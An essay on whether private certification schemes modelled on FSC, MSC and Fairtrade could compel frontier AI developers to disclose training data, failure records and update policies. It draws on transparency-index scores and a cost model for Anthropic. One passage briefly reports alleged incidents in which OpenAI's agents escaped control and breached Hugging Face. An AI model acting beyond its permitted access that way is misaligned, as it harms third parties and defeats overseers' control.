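# Can private certification schemes compel frontier AI developers to disclose?

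## Private certification and what frontier AI developers keep back

In private certification, an organisation outside government writes a standard and an inspector checks a company against it. A company that passes receives a certificate and usually a label for its products. Timber, fish and coffee have carried such labels for decades, and no law requires anyone to apply for one. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. They hold a lot of information that customers, regulators and researchers want but mostly can't get.

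Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, explain why certification might suit such a case. Outsiders can discover some qualities of a product only by pooling many observations, such as whether an AI system treats one group of users worse than another. Other qualities, which Cihon and colleagues call Potemkin attributes, can't be discovered from outside at all. These include how thoroughly a company tested a system before release and, for the most part, where its training data came from. A user may get a model to reproduce a page of a novel, but the page won't show whether the company paid for the book.

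### How a scheme works

Auld (2012), in *Emerging Private Governance*, compared programmes for forests, fisheries and coffee and found that all of them had four parts: a label, a system of inspection, a written standard, and a governing structure that determines who may revise the standard and who may inspect. The scheme owner writes the standard and owns the label. A certifier inspects the applicant and grants or refuses the certificate. Another body accredits the certifiers, which means it approves them and checks on them.

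The Forest Stewardship Council certifies forests and, separately, the firms that process and sell forest products. Its roughly 1,200 members, from global companies to Indigenous peoples, vote in environmental, social and economic chambers, which have equal weight. Applicants for certification get a quote from a certifier and contract with it directly.

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) runs a certification scheme for wild-capture fisheries and the supply chain behind its blue label. The fishery pays the certifier, and MSC receives none of the money. Based on what fisheries have told it, MSC estimates that an assessment costs between £12,000 and £94,000.

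Fairtrade is a label for crops such as coffee that concerns the terms on which farmers sell them. Auld notes that coffee growers with a history of organised cooperatives find fair-trade certification easier to join because its requirements already fit the way they work.

A forestry company that wants the FSC label must first get its own documents in order. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Sustainable Forest Management (SFM) Toolbox* lists a coherent written management plan among the basic requirements and warns that certification can be slow where an applicant's documentation is poor. FSC explains that the company then approaches one or more certifiers and signs an agreement with the one it prefers. The certifier audits the site, writes a report and bases its decision on it. If the company falls short, the certifier sets out corrective actions, and a further audit can follow once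 the company has dealt with them. A certificate lasts five years, with a surveillance audit every year. According to FSC's *Forest Management Certification*, the applicant must also answer a questionnaire for FSC and sign a trademark licence agreement before it can hold a certificate, so it has obligations to FSC as well as to the certifier.

Fisheries go through much the same process, with some additions. LRQA's *Marine Stewardship Council FAQs GB 2025* (2025), a certifier's guide for its clients, recommends a preliminary review before the full assessment. During the full assessment, the certifier takes evidence from scientists, campaign groups and industry. The whole process can take 12 to 18 months.

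MSC also has unusually explicit rules for applicants that are strong in some areas and weaker in others. The certifier scores a fishery on 25 performance indicators, where 60 is the minimum acceptable, 80 is global best practice and 100 is the state of the art. The indicators are grouped under three principles: the health of the fish stock, the effect on the ecosystem, and the quality of management. To pass, a fishery needs at least 60 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 under each principle. A fishery that scores between 60 and 79 on an indicator can still be certified, on condition that it raises that score to 80, typically within five years.

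Under that rule, a scheme owner could conditionally certify frontier AI developers, few of which could meet a demanding disclosure standard when they applied, and ask for the remaining disclosures later. But a developer could also advertise the label for years before disclosing the awkward items.

Nearly all disclosure in these schemes happens during the audit, when the inspector sees the site and the company's files. Shoppers see only a logo. A scheme can therefore get companies to disclose a lot to the certifier in confidence while making very little public.

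An AI certification scheme would also be starting early compared with those in other industries. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, draws on interviews with experts in fields such as aerospace, cybersecurity and medical devices. It reports that certification was consistently among the last governance tools to mature, after principles, technical standards and methods of checking. In some of those fields regulation had created the demand for certificates, while in others companies wanted them for commercial advantage. Many AI standards were still drafts in 2023.

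### Three kinds of record

**Training-data provenance** is a record of where a model's training data came from and on what legal terms the developer obtained it, such as a list of the news archives a company has licensed and what it paid for each. The press has reported many such deals, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that only IBM, of the thirteen developers examined, disclosed its licensed sources.

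The obvious reason developers don't disclose their training sources is copyright, since a list would identify potential plaintiffs. Anthropic has already settled one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues think the litigation discourages openness across the industry. Google cites a different risk, data poisoning, in which someone who knows a model's sources plants corrupted material in them.

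**Failure-mode documentation** records how a model or its safeguards have gone wrong, or can be expected to. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over 80 incidents in which, the state says, the company lost control of its AI. Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, reports that the suit cites a July incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. A proper record of that breach would cover what the agents did, which safeguard missed it and how long the company took to notice.

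Companies would understandably rather not publish information about their products' risks, partly because it is embarrassing. Wan and colleagues add that developers publish results on capabilities because those help sales, while reports of risk could invite lawsuits from customers the product has harmed.

**An update policy** is the set of rules on when a developer may change a released model, how it retests the model and whom it tells. Amazon used to publish part of one. In 2024 it promised customers of its Titan models that it would notify them of each new version and give them time to migrate. In 2025, when asked the same question about its newer Nova models, it answered that it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol, though its cloud platform does label each model with a stage in its life cycle. Neither Amazon nor Wan and colleagues explain the change. Companies probably keep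 such rules private to preserve their freedom, since a company that has published a notice period has to honour it even when a competitor releases something better.

Developers cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold almost everything. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of their 100 questions, saying it withholds the information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google argues more specifically that a rival could work out its approach from the amount of computation behind a model, combined with facts about the model's size, architecture and data, and that the same facts could help an attacker.

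The security argument has some merit, but it looks weaker than the commercial one. When Wan and colleagues asked thirteen developers how they protect their models from theft, eight answered adequately, including Google and Anthropic, even though a security team might be expected to refuse such a question.

A private inspector would also address some of these motives better than others. A certifier that keeps documents confidential could partly ease a company's worries about rivals and data poisoners, because those worries are about who reads the documents. It would help less with the fear of a lawsuit, because a court may be able to order the documents produced despite a promise of confidentiality.

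### What developers publish now

The best measure of what developers now disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities have produced since 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products.) For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its flagship model and awarded a point for each adequate disclosure. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power; thirty concern the model itself; and thirty-six concern its distribution and use. Two team members scored every answer independently, then settled their differences, which occurred in about one case in ten.

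For the 2025 edition the team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public sources. All thirteen could then correct or add to their entries, and these changes raised scores by almost ten points on average. The final scores therefore slightly overstate what developers publish without being asked.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The last two columns below give each company's results on two groups of questions about training data. "Acquisition" covers how the company obtained the data, and "properties" covers matters such as its size, its mix of languages and whether any outsider has access to it.

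| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Data acquisition, 2025 | Data properties, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | 58% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 25% | 0% |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 33% | 0% |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | 17% | 20% |
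| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | 17% | 20% |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The companies are most secretive about training data. They averaged 31% on data acquisition and 15% on data properties, the lowest result for any group of questions, and eight of the thirteen scored zero on properties. Stanford HAI's summary of the findings, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), reports that only IBM gives outside parties such as auditors access to its training data.

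Disclosure about failures is uneven. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI assessed their model's risks before release and published the results alongside it, and only three companies published any evidence of how well their safeguards work. Developers appeared to do better on updates. All thirteen publish a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, have no public protocol for versions and retirements. A change log records only past changes, so customers can't use it to plan for future ones. None of the Index's hundred questions is about retesting a model after an update, so it provides no baseline for that part of an update policy.

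The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. For the 2025 edition, the researchers replaced 55 of their 100 questions, made several others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. These changes could explain much of the fall, but not all of it. Wan and colleagues also found companies withdrawing answers they had previously given to questions that stayed the same. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data, and OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

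That drop in participation is probably the most useful finding here for anyone designing a certificate, because the Index is a private attempt to get companies to disclose, with a public ranking as its only reward. It worked rather well in 2024, when companies each made new information public on an average of 16.6 questions. A year later, most of the companies contacted declined or didn't reply, and one told the researchers that its team was too busy.

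Wan and colleagues take the wide spread in scores as a sign that openness is mainly a matter of choice, since no company is forced to score above zero or prevented from scoring 95. That inference is weaker for frontier developers. The three companies at the top sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so have reason to ask about its data. IBM puts the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, a small project by the industry's standards. The large American developers in the middle of the table (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these five want to avoid a very low rank and see little benefit in a high one. Wan and colleagues also don't expect current market forces to bring improvement on the most opaque topics, including training data.

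Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that California and the European Union have both passed laws requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, but doubts that these summaries reveal much about the decisions behind a dataset. The EU's penalties took effect in August 2026, too late to affect these scores. Can a private scheme, whose only sanction is to refuse a certificate, get frontier developers to hand over records that go beyond what the law requires and that a public ranking could not obtain?

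## What it means to compel, and the argument that a private scheme can do it

Denying a company a certificate hurts it only if it wants one. Whether a scheme can compel a company therefore depends on what the company would lose without a certificate, and on what "compel" means. A court order compels, and in a looser sense so does a large customer that threatens to buy elsewhere. A private body can use some kinds of compulsion but not all.

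### Legal duties, contracts, markets and public pressure

A legal duty binds a company whether or not it agrees. A court can order a developer to produce its training records and punish it for refusing. No scheme owner or certifier has that power. A legislature could give a private inspector some of it, but the compulsion would then come from the law.

A contract term binds a company because the company signed it. The *Group License Agreement* that FSC (2020) wrote for forest groups and companies with several sites shows how much a private body can ask for by contract. The licensee gets free use of the FSC name and logo. In return, it must keep records of every member or site it allows to use the logo, and the certifier may inspect and copy those records. FSC may publish details of the licensee's certificate, including product data and reports. The licensee must also follow reasonable instructions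 from FSC and the certifier, and FSC can change the certification requirements during the contract.

The wider right to inspect a company comes from a separate contract with the certifier. One German certifier, TÜV NORD, sets its terms in its *General Conditions for Forest Management and Chain of custody Certification Schemes*. If a first-stage audit is required, the client has to provide every document relevant to its management system, including its procedures and internal audit records. In an FSC audit, as described in TÜV NORD's *Opis certifikacijske procedure FSC*, the auditor compares purchase papers, delivery notes and invoices for the certified product, and may enter the premises only with an escort. A journalist or a competitor could hardly get these records, but the auditor sees them because the client has agreed to it in advance.

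The penalty for breaking the terms is loss of the mark. If a licensee can't show that it is complying, FSC may suspend the licence, and the company must immediately stop using the logo and selling its products as certified. The certifier must check that it has stopped, at the company's expense if this takes a visit. A suspended company must also tell all its certified customers in writing within three days, according to answers about FSC's rules published by Earthsight, a non-profit that investigates environmental crime.

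FSC has since tightened the licence. According to *General Information about the TLA*, FSC's guide to the current version, a company caught deliberately selling uncertified goods as certified is blocked, and no certifier may certify it again until it fixes the problem and pays a penalty. FSC sets the penalty based on how long the false claim lasted, how serious it was and how much the company can afford. A private body can therefore impose something like a fine, although its main hold over a company that won't pay is the company's wish to be certified again.

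Disputes under the 2020 agreement go to a single private arbitrator in Cologne, and either side can also end the agreement with three months' notice. A company that dislikes a new demand can therefore leave, and the certifier will learn nothing beyond what it has already seen. This would be a serious weakness in a scheme that collected records of AI failures. A developer could hold the certificate through a quiet year, suffer a bad incident and give notice before the next audit. Buyers could see that the licence had ended, because FSC publishes the status of each one, but they wouldn't learn why.

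Companies stay in a certification scheme mostly to avoid losing a market. If enough buyers refuse uncertified products, a company without a certificate loses sales and may have little real choice, even though nobody has ordered it to do anything. The scheme owner can recruit buyers and publicise the label, but it doesn't control this threat, because the buyers decide whether to keep their promise to refuse an uncertified product when it is cheaper or better.

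Public pressure works on a company's reputation. *The emergence of non-state market-driven (NSMD) global environmental governance*, a chapter comparing certification across industries, describes firms that environmental groups "coerced and cajoled" into taking part. A scheme owner can try this too, for instance by naming companies that refuse to apply. This pressure can wear off, as falling participation in the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests. Campaigners probably do best when they can persuade a company's customers, because embarrassment then leads to lost sales.

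A private body can therefore write a demanding contract and encourage buyers and campaigners. But the contract binds only companies that sign it, and their reason to sign has to come mostly from the market.

### Authority that comes from buyers

Political scientists call schemes that get their power this way non-state market-driven governance systems, the name Cashore (2002) used in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance*. Non-governmental organisations had set up schemes for responsible environmental and social practices without going to governments for authority. They turned to the supply chain, both to reward companies and to force them to comply. Pacific Institute (2013), an American research organisation, defines these systems in a literature review as ones in which the power to make rules comes from companies along the supply chain, and each company judges for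 itself whether to comply. Under self-regulation, by contrast, companies write the rules for their own conduct.

If a furniture retailer decides to sell only certified wood, a factory that wants its orders must buy certified timber, so the sawmill must buy certified logs and the forest owner must let an inspector in. Each company imposes the rule on its supplier as a condition of sale, and none needs legal authority beyond the freedom to choose whom to buy from.

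Bernstein and Cashore (2007) argue that schemes of this type offer the strongest regulation among the private alternatives, which include corporate social responsibility and public–private partnerships. They say that tracking responsible goods along the supply chain encourages companies to comply. They also think these schemes aim for political legitimacy, which is more durable than commercial advantage. Firms and activists would come to accept the scheme's rule as "appropriate and justified", and a company would then follow a new requirement partly because it thought the scheme had the right to set it. A new AI scheme would not yet have this legitimacy, so it would have to rely on leverage alone at first.

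In AI, the supply chain runs from the developer to the software companies that build on its models, and to the banks, hospitals and government departments that use the software. A hospital could ask its software vendor for a certificate, and the vendor would have to ask the developer. But this chain has unusually few developers at the top. A retailer that drops one forest owner can find many others, while a software vendor that needs a frontier model has only a handful of companies to choose from.

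### The argument in five premises

The argument that a private certificate can compel a frontier developer to disclose depends on five premises:

1. Someone the developer needs will insist on the certificate.
2. No easier certificate will do instead.
3. The certifier inspects honestly.
4. What the certifier learns reaches those who need it.
5. The certifier can check what the developer tells it.

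The argument holds only if all five are true. If they are, the developer applies and opens its records, and outsiders learn something reliable they couldn't have found out themselves.

A private scheme can't work unless someone demands its certificate. Cihon and colleagues, reviewing management research, conclude that voluntary schemes can succeed without regulation where there is demand, for example from corporate customers who value what the certificate stands for. Failing the assessment must also hurt the developer's reputation or sales. Cihon and colleagues add that a scheme may have to advertise its value so that customers know to penalise a company that fails. The demand could also come from an insurer, an investor or a supplier of computing power, as long as the developer can't easily replace it.

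Even a determined buyer will get a logo and no new information if it asks only for "an AI certificate", because the developer will look for the scheme with the weakest requirements. The buyer has to name a scheme, or at least specify the disclosures that an acceptable scheme must require.

A similar problem can arise inside a single scheme, because the applicant usually chooses and pays its certifier. Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, studied forests that held an FSC certificate at some point between 2015 and 2019, using violations reported in certifiers' annual audits. The certifiers all granted the same label but differed considerably in strictness, and forest managers were willing to pay substantially more for lenient ones.

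An honest certifier can still be fooled. If a developer lists the news archives it has licensed, an inspector can call each publisher to confirm the deal, but it is much harder to establish that the list is complete. Cihon and colleagues recommend that assessors gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and assess continuously, not just once. In 2021 they thought that methods for certifying AI accurately were at an early stage, with documentation of training data and model characteristics perhaps the most mature.

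It also matters who receives the information. A bank choosing a supplier may need to know only that the developer passed. An author who wants to know whether a model was trained on her books learns nothing from a pass. A security researcher would want the details of a failure, but an attacker might want them too. Each wider audience makes the certificate more useful but the developer more reluctant to apply for it. The cost of that reluctance can be roughly estimated.

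### The condition for joining

A developer that cares only about money will accept a scheme's terms if refusing them would cost more:

*profit lost by refusing > audit cost + expected liability + value of the secrets put at risk*

The profit lost by refusing is what the developer would have earned from buyers who go elsewhere, minus what it earns by selling the same capacity to someone else. Expected liability is how much disclosure raises the chance of a legal claim, multiplied by the size of the claim. The value of the secrets put at risk is the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do.

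Several of the premises affect this calculation. If buyers will accept an easier certificate, the developer loses nothing by refusing the harder one, so the left side falls to zero. If the certifier publishes more of what it learns, the right side grows.

Forest owners seem to behave roughly as the condition predicts. In 2014 FSC changed its standard to try to make certified forests keep at least 80% of their intact forest landscape (large areas of undisturbed forest) in its natural state. Isman et al. compared Russian logging concessions that contained such forest with concessions that didn't. The change made certification more demanding for companies with intact forest, and they became less likely to obtain or keep it. The researchers found signs that the rule helped conserve intact forest in the concessions that stayed certified, but no reduction in the loss of tree cover there.

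Isman's model of the wider FSC market supports the same conclusion. In the model, forcing certifiers to be stricter improves certified forests but drives some owners out, so as strictness increases, the average across all forests, certified or not, first rises and then falls. The owner of an AI scheme would face the same trade-off whenever it considered adding a record to its list. Cihon and colleagues warn that even applicants who would pass may stay away if the assessment is too onerous.

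### A worked example: Anthropic over one year

Anthropic is a convenient company on which to test the condition because it published detailed accounts in the autumn of 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's filing that it had revenue of $17 billion in that quarter, which would be $68 billion over a year at the same rate. If half of each dollar of sales is profit that the company would lose if the buyer left, all its buyers together are worth $34 billion a year in profit.

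Suppose instead that the scheme demands training-data provenance records. If disclosure adds a 50% chance of another bill the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, its expected cost is $0.75 billion, leaving out the audit fee and the value of secrets for now. That is about 2.2% of $34 billion. The company therefore does better to disclose if buyers worth more than 2.2% of its revenue, or $1.5 billion a year in sales, would otherwise leave.

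That looks like a low bar. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. At $10 million each, 150 of them would be enough, and the biggest presumably spend far more.

But a buyer's departure hurts less when others are waiting to take its place. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic was struggling to get enough computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Patience (2026), a technology analyst, cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude had had work slowed or blocked by usage limits in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. If Anthropic could resell 90% of the capacity the departing buyers had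 used, it would lose only a tenth of the profit, and buyers worth about 22% of revenue would have to be ready to leave. That is $15 billion a year, or an average of $60 million from each of the 250 largest customers.

| Input | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Reported |
| Revenue over a year | $68 billion | Calculated, assuming four equal quarters |
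| Profit lost per dollar of lost sales | 50 cents | Assumed |
| Book-piracy settlement | $1.5 billion | Reported |
| Size of a further bill | $1.5 billion | Assumed equal to the settlement |
| Added chance of that bill | 50% | Assumed |
| Audit cost and value of secrets | Zero | Assumed |
| Share of freed capacity resold | None, or 90% | Assumed |

The assumed figures do most of the work, so it helps to see how much the answer moves when they change.

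| Version | Revenue that must be ready to leave, no resale | With 90% resold |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2.2% | 22% |
| 42 cents of profit lost per dollar | 2.6% | 26% |
| 85 cents of profit lost per dollar | 1.3% | 13% |
| 10% added chance of the bill | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| A bill of $15 billion | 22% | More than all of it |

The profit margin does not matter very much. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that computing took 58% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second, which leaves 42 cents of each dollar before salaries and other costs. But much of that computing goes into developing future models, which Anthropic would still pay for if a customer left. Serving customers cost only $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.28 billion, according to Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's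 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. On those figures, the company would lose about 85 cents of profit with each dollar of lost sales. The true loss is probably a little lower, since about half of the third quarter's computing came from expensive short-term deals, and Anthropic could let some of those lapse if demand fell. The assumed 50 cents is therefore a fairly low estimate of the developer's loss.

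The 90% resale rate changes the result tenfold and is the least certain number in the example. It might be right for the first few customers to leave, but it is less plausible if $15 billion of business leaves, because the company would have to find that much new demand at the old prices. The shortage may also end. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Herrera and Kahn point out that the company owes much of its cloud spending whether or not customers use the capacity, while many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. If the new data centres open faster than demand grows, losing customers will leave machines idle, and buyers will regain leverage. Anthropic is trying to protect itself by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.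 Those customers can credibly threaten to leave only when their contracts come up for renewal.

The size of the legal bill matters just as much. At $15 billion, ten times the book settlement, customers accounting for 22% of Anthropic's business would have to be ready to leave, even with no resale. With resale, no boycott could be large enough. Anthropic's lawyers know far better than any buyer which of these bills is realistic, and a developer with the most to hide would need the most pressure to disclose. Confidentiality would reduce the pressure needed. If showing the records only to a certifier cut the added chance of a claim to 10%, customers worth less than half a percent of revenue could be enough in the version without resale.

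Audit fees would add little to the 2.2%. An audit costing $100 million, vastly more than any fishery pays, would add 0.3 percentage points. The cost of exposing secrets is much harder to estimate. If a leak would cost the company $5 billion and the scheme created a one-in-ten chance of it, that risk would add 1.5 points. If the company believed its training methods were worth $50 billion, the same chance of losing that value would add 15.

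A single year is also an arbitrary period. The settlement was a one-off payment, while a customer who leaves may stay away for several years. Over three years at the same level of sales, the 2.2% falls to about 0.7%. But a developer that trains each new model on new data would face new risks with each disclosure.

A scheme owner would have more leverage over Anthropic than over a developer that earns most of its revenue from individual subscriptions. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and these are the buyers most likely to have a purchasing department that asks for certificates.

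All these percentages assume that departing buyers can switch to a certified developer. If every frontier developer refused certification, a bank that needed a frontier model would have to buy an uncertified one, and no developer would lose a sale by refusing. The threat of lost sales becomes real only when at least one developer has signed.

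## How buyers gave forest, fisheries and fair-trade certifiers leverage

In 1991 a group of British retailers promised, with WWF, to buy wood only from well-managed forests, but nobody had a credible way of telling which forests those were. The FSC was founded two years later. In WWF's *Celebrating 20 Years of Responsible Forestry and Trade*, a member of the original group, who worked for Sainsbury's at the time, gives much of the credit to the retailers' demand. These retailers, whose demand came before the certificate, are the best evidence for the premise that a private scheme can get its power from someone the supplier needs.

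### B&Q traces its wood

B&Q, Britain's largest chain of do-it-yourself stores, was in the group from the start. According to B&Q's *Responsibly sourced wood & paper*, outsiders had challenged the company to prove that it wasn't selling wood from threatened rainforests, and it couldn't because it didn't know where much of its wood came from. Alan Knight, its head of social responsibility, recalled in a speech reported by the timber trade magazine TTJ that some of the sources turned out to be bad once the company found them, and that many sustainability claims were unsupported.

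According to Judge's *From Forest To Furniture*, a presentation for B&Q's parent group Kingfisher, B&Q asked its suppliers in 1990 to identify all their timber sources. It began to audit those sources in 1992, and by 1993 it knew where virtually all its timber came from. It did not set a certification target until 1995, when it required all its timber to have FSC certification by 1999.

B&Q therefore got provenance records from its suppliers before it asked for certificates, presumably because the suppliers wanted to keep its business. It asked for certificates later because a shop can't easily judge whether a distant forest is well run. A large enough buyer of AI might also get some records just by asking. But most sawmills, unlike AI developers, had little to lose by naming their sources.

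B&Q missed its target. Judge reports that virtually all its timber had independent certification in 1999, but not all of that was FSC. Knight's figures from about two years later were 70% FSC, 20% certified to Finland's national standard, and 10% still in progress. This was still a big change, because B&Q hadn't known where its timber came from at the start of the decade.

The buyers' group also grew. It had 47 members by 1995 and over 100 by late 2001, when a fifth of the timber sold in Britain came from FSC-certified forests, according to TTJ's report on the group's tenth anniversary. Some of the certified timber came from Britain's public forests. The Forestry Commission, which ran them, had all 800,000 hectares certified in 1999, about a quarter of the UK's woodland on today's figures. The buyers' group had lobbied for the national standard that made the certification possible.

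But the Commission's director-general, David Bills, used the anniversary to complain that more than 70% of British timber now came from certified forests, yet less than 10% still carried the label when it reached the end user. Growers had paid for certificates, and he told the buyers they still had to do their part by showing a preference for certified wood. The forests have nonetheless stayed in the scheme, and FSC UK (2025) puts the certified share of UK woodland at 44%.

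### The campaign against Home Depot

American campaigners turned to buyers after their earlier campaigns failed to stop logging from moving elsewhere. Krill (2001), an organiser at the San Francisco campaign group Rainforest Action Network, describes this in *Felling the Lumbering Giants*. After the group's campaign saved a redwood forest in California, cedar from British Columbia replaced the redwood in shops. When it campaigned to protect one part of British Columbia's coast, the logging company moved further north. By 1997 the campaigners had decided to target Home Depot, the world's largest home improvement retailer, because it sold wood from all these places.

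The protests were partly a response to a promise that Home Depot had made to the campaigners a year earlier and not kept, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood*. Krill counts more than 600 demonstrations at Home Depot stores, with banners, civil disobedience and hijacked intercoms. More than a quarter of a million people signed petitions or sent letters and drawings, and some towns refused permits for new stores. In Toronto, an activist in a bear costume fixed himself to the rafters above a cash register. Home Depot's Canadian chief executive later told the group that she hadn't paid attention to the protests until then.

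A shareholder resolution calling on Home Depot to phase out old-growth wood won 11% of the vote in May 1999, according to Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm that co-filed it. The company gave in anyway. On 26 August its chief executive, Arthur Blank, promised to stop selling wood from endangered areas by the end of 2002 and to give preference to certified wood. BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* (1999) called the pledge major but "somewhat vague". The company's statement didn't name the FSC, though the head of an American group promoting certified wood said that no other scheme then fitted the statement's description.

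Krill credits the protests, though an organiser has reason to do so. Home Depot says it has stocked FSC products since 1994, so it already had some interest in certified wood. Its rivals' responses are better evidence that campaigners had frightened the industry. Lowe's, the second-largest chain, sent Rainforest Action Network a letter promising a faster and stronger policy within two months, before anyone had demonstrated against it. Two of the largest home builders agreed to the group's demands a week before protests against them were due to start. BuildingGreen's *Lowe's Releases Statement on Wood Purchasing Policies* records that, a year after Home Depot's pledge, Lowe's went further than its rival and named the FSC as its preferred scheme.

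By early 2001, eleven retailers and builders had made pledges. Krill estimates that together they accounted for over 20% of wood sales in the United States.

Home Depot's own share of the market is easy to overstate. Rainforest Action Network and BuildingGreen both put it at close to 10% of the world's lumber, while Krill puts it at 10% of the American market. Home Depot's *Wood Purchasing Policy* (2022) puts its sales at less than 1% of all the wood cut worldwide, but that understates its share of the lumber market because much of the wood cut becomes fuel or paper. Krill's figure is probably the most useful, and it means that an American sawmill that refused Home Depot's terms could still sell to roughly 90% of its home market.

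### What the suppliers did

Home Depot did buy more certified wood. According to a 2003 news report republished by IATP, an American policy institute, the number of vendors supplying it with FSC products rose from five in 1999 to 40 in 2002, and its purchases of them rose from $20 million to over $200 million a year. But the company sold about $5 billion of wood products annually, so FSC wood made up about 4% of the total, or slightly more after allowing for Home Depot's mark-up. The average vendor's FSC sales to Home Depot rose only from $4 million to about $5 million a year, which was worthwhile for a small mill but too little to make one of America's largest logging companies change how it managed its forests.

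Those companies mostly refused. Sasser, Prakash and colleagues, in *Direct Targeting as an NGO Political Strategy*, used firm-level data to examine why campaigns aimed directly at American forest companies had not brought them into the FSC, which European firms had joined widely. They conclude that the companies wanted to keep control of the rules they worked under, and were on hostile terms with the campaigners who backed the FSC. So the companies chose the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which their own trade association sponsored. The pressure had led them to accept that they needed a certificate, but it hadn't determined which one.

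The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Coming to a store near you* describes FSC certification as costly and says it generally earned companies no premium on their products. Georgia-Pacific, International Paper and Weyerhaeuser had all chosen outside verification under the SFI.

J.D. Irving, a family-owned Canadian company that managed over two million hectares, was an exception. Lawson and Cashore, in *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification*, trace its decision to certify partly to Home Depot, a customer it had been in contact with since 1993. Irving also wanted to answer critics of its clearcutting and stand out from its competitors. It won its first FSC certificate in October 1998, ten months before Home Depot's pledge, so it was responding to what it thought its customer would want. It later pulled out of the FSC in the Canadian Maritimes but stayed in it in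 Maine. Each region wrote its own detailed standards, and Irving felt shut out in the Maritimes, where some of its strongest critics had joined the talks.

The threat worked best on exporters of tropical wood. Krill reports that Home Depot stopped placing new orders for products made from lauan, a Southeast Asian hardwood, and that Lowe's cancelled a contract for tropical dowels and bought American birch ones. Dowel suppliers are easy to replace. In 2001, the Christian Science Monitor's *'Good wood' labeling* described Inhutani I, an Indonesian state logging company that had spent 18 months trying to get a 500-square-mile forest certified. "We could lose customers if we don't get certified," its development director said.

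Inhutani met most of the FSC's criteria but couldn't meet the rest, because illegal loggers had moved into its forest and were cutting the trees it had promised to spare. Local officials did nothing about its complaints. The buyers had ample leverage over Inhutani, but it still couldn't get certified because it didn't control what happened in the forest the certifier would inspect.

There was also too little certified wood to meet demand. A WWF ecologist told the same newspaper that Home Depot alone could use up the world's supply in about a day. The former Sainsbury's employee at WWF agrees that by 2002 demand far exceeded supply, and that forests in the Congo Basin, the Amazon and Borneo weren't getting certified at all. Retailers had promised more than they could buy, and Krill was already worried that they would use the shortage as an excuse.

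The longer record suggests she was right to worry. Home Depot's 2022 account lists real changes, such as shifting more than 80% of the lauan in its doors to more sustainable sources. It also describes the effect on its supply chain as "minor changes", with over 60 suppliers of FSC products in two decades and roughly the same mix of countries as in 1999. The environmental group NRDC points out that the company has never defined the "endangered" regions it promised to avoid. Its policy is precise about the Congo Basin, where it won't accept wood without FSC certification. Yet *Failing the Forest* (2024), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), reported that the company was selling doors faced with okoume from the Congo Basin that couldn't have been FSC-certified. If that is right, Home Depot was either not checking compliance with its own rule or not enforcing it.

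### Fish, tea and coffee

The MSC and Fairtrade also depend on large buyers, though campaigners are less prominent in their history. Auld told Carleton University that certification is no longer just a way of informing shoppers, and that major corporations such as Walmart and Unilever increasingly use it to support their sustainability claims. These companies want certificates to protect themselves, so they will keep asking suppliers for them after protests end.

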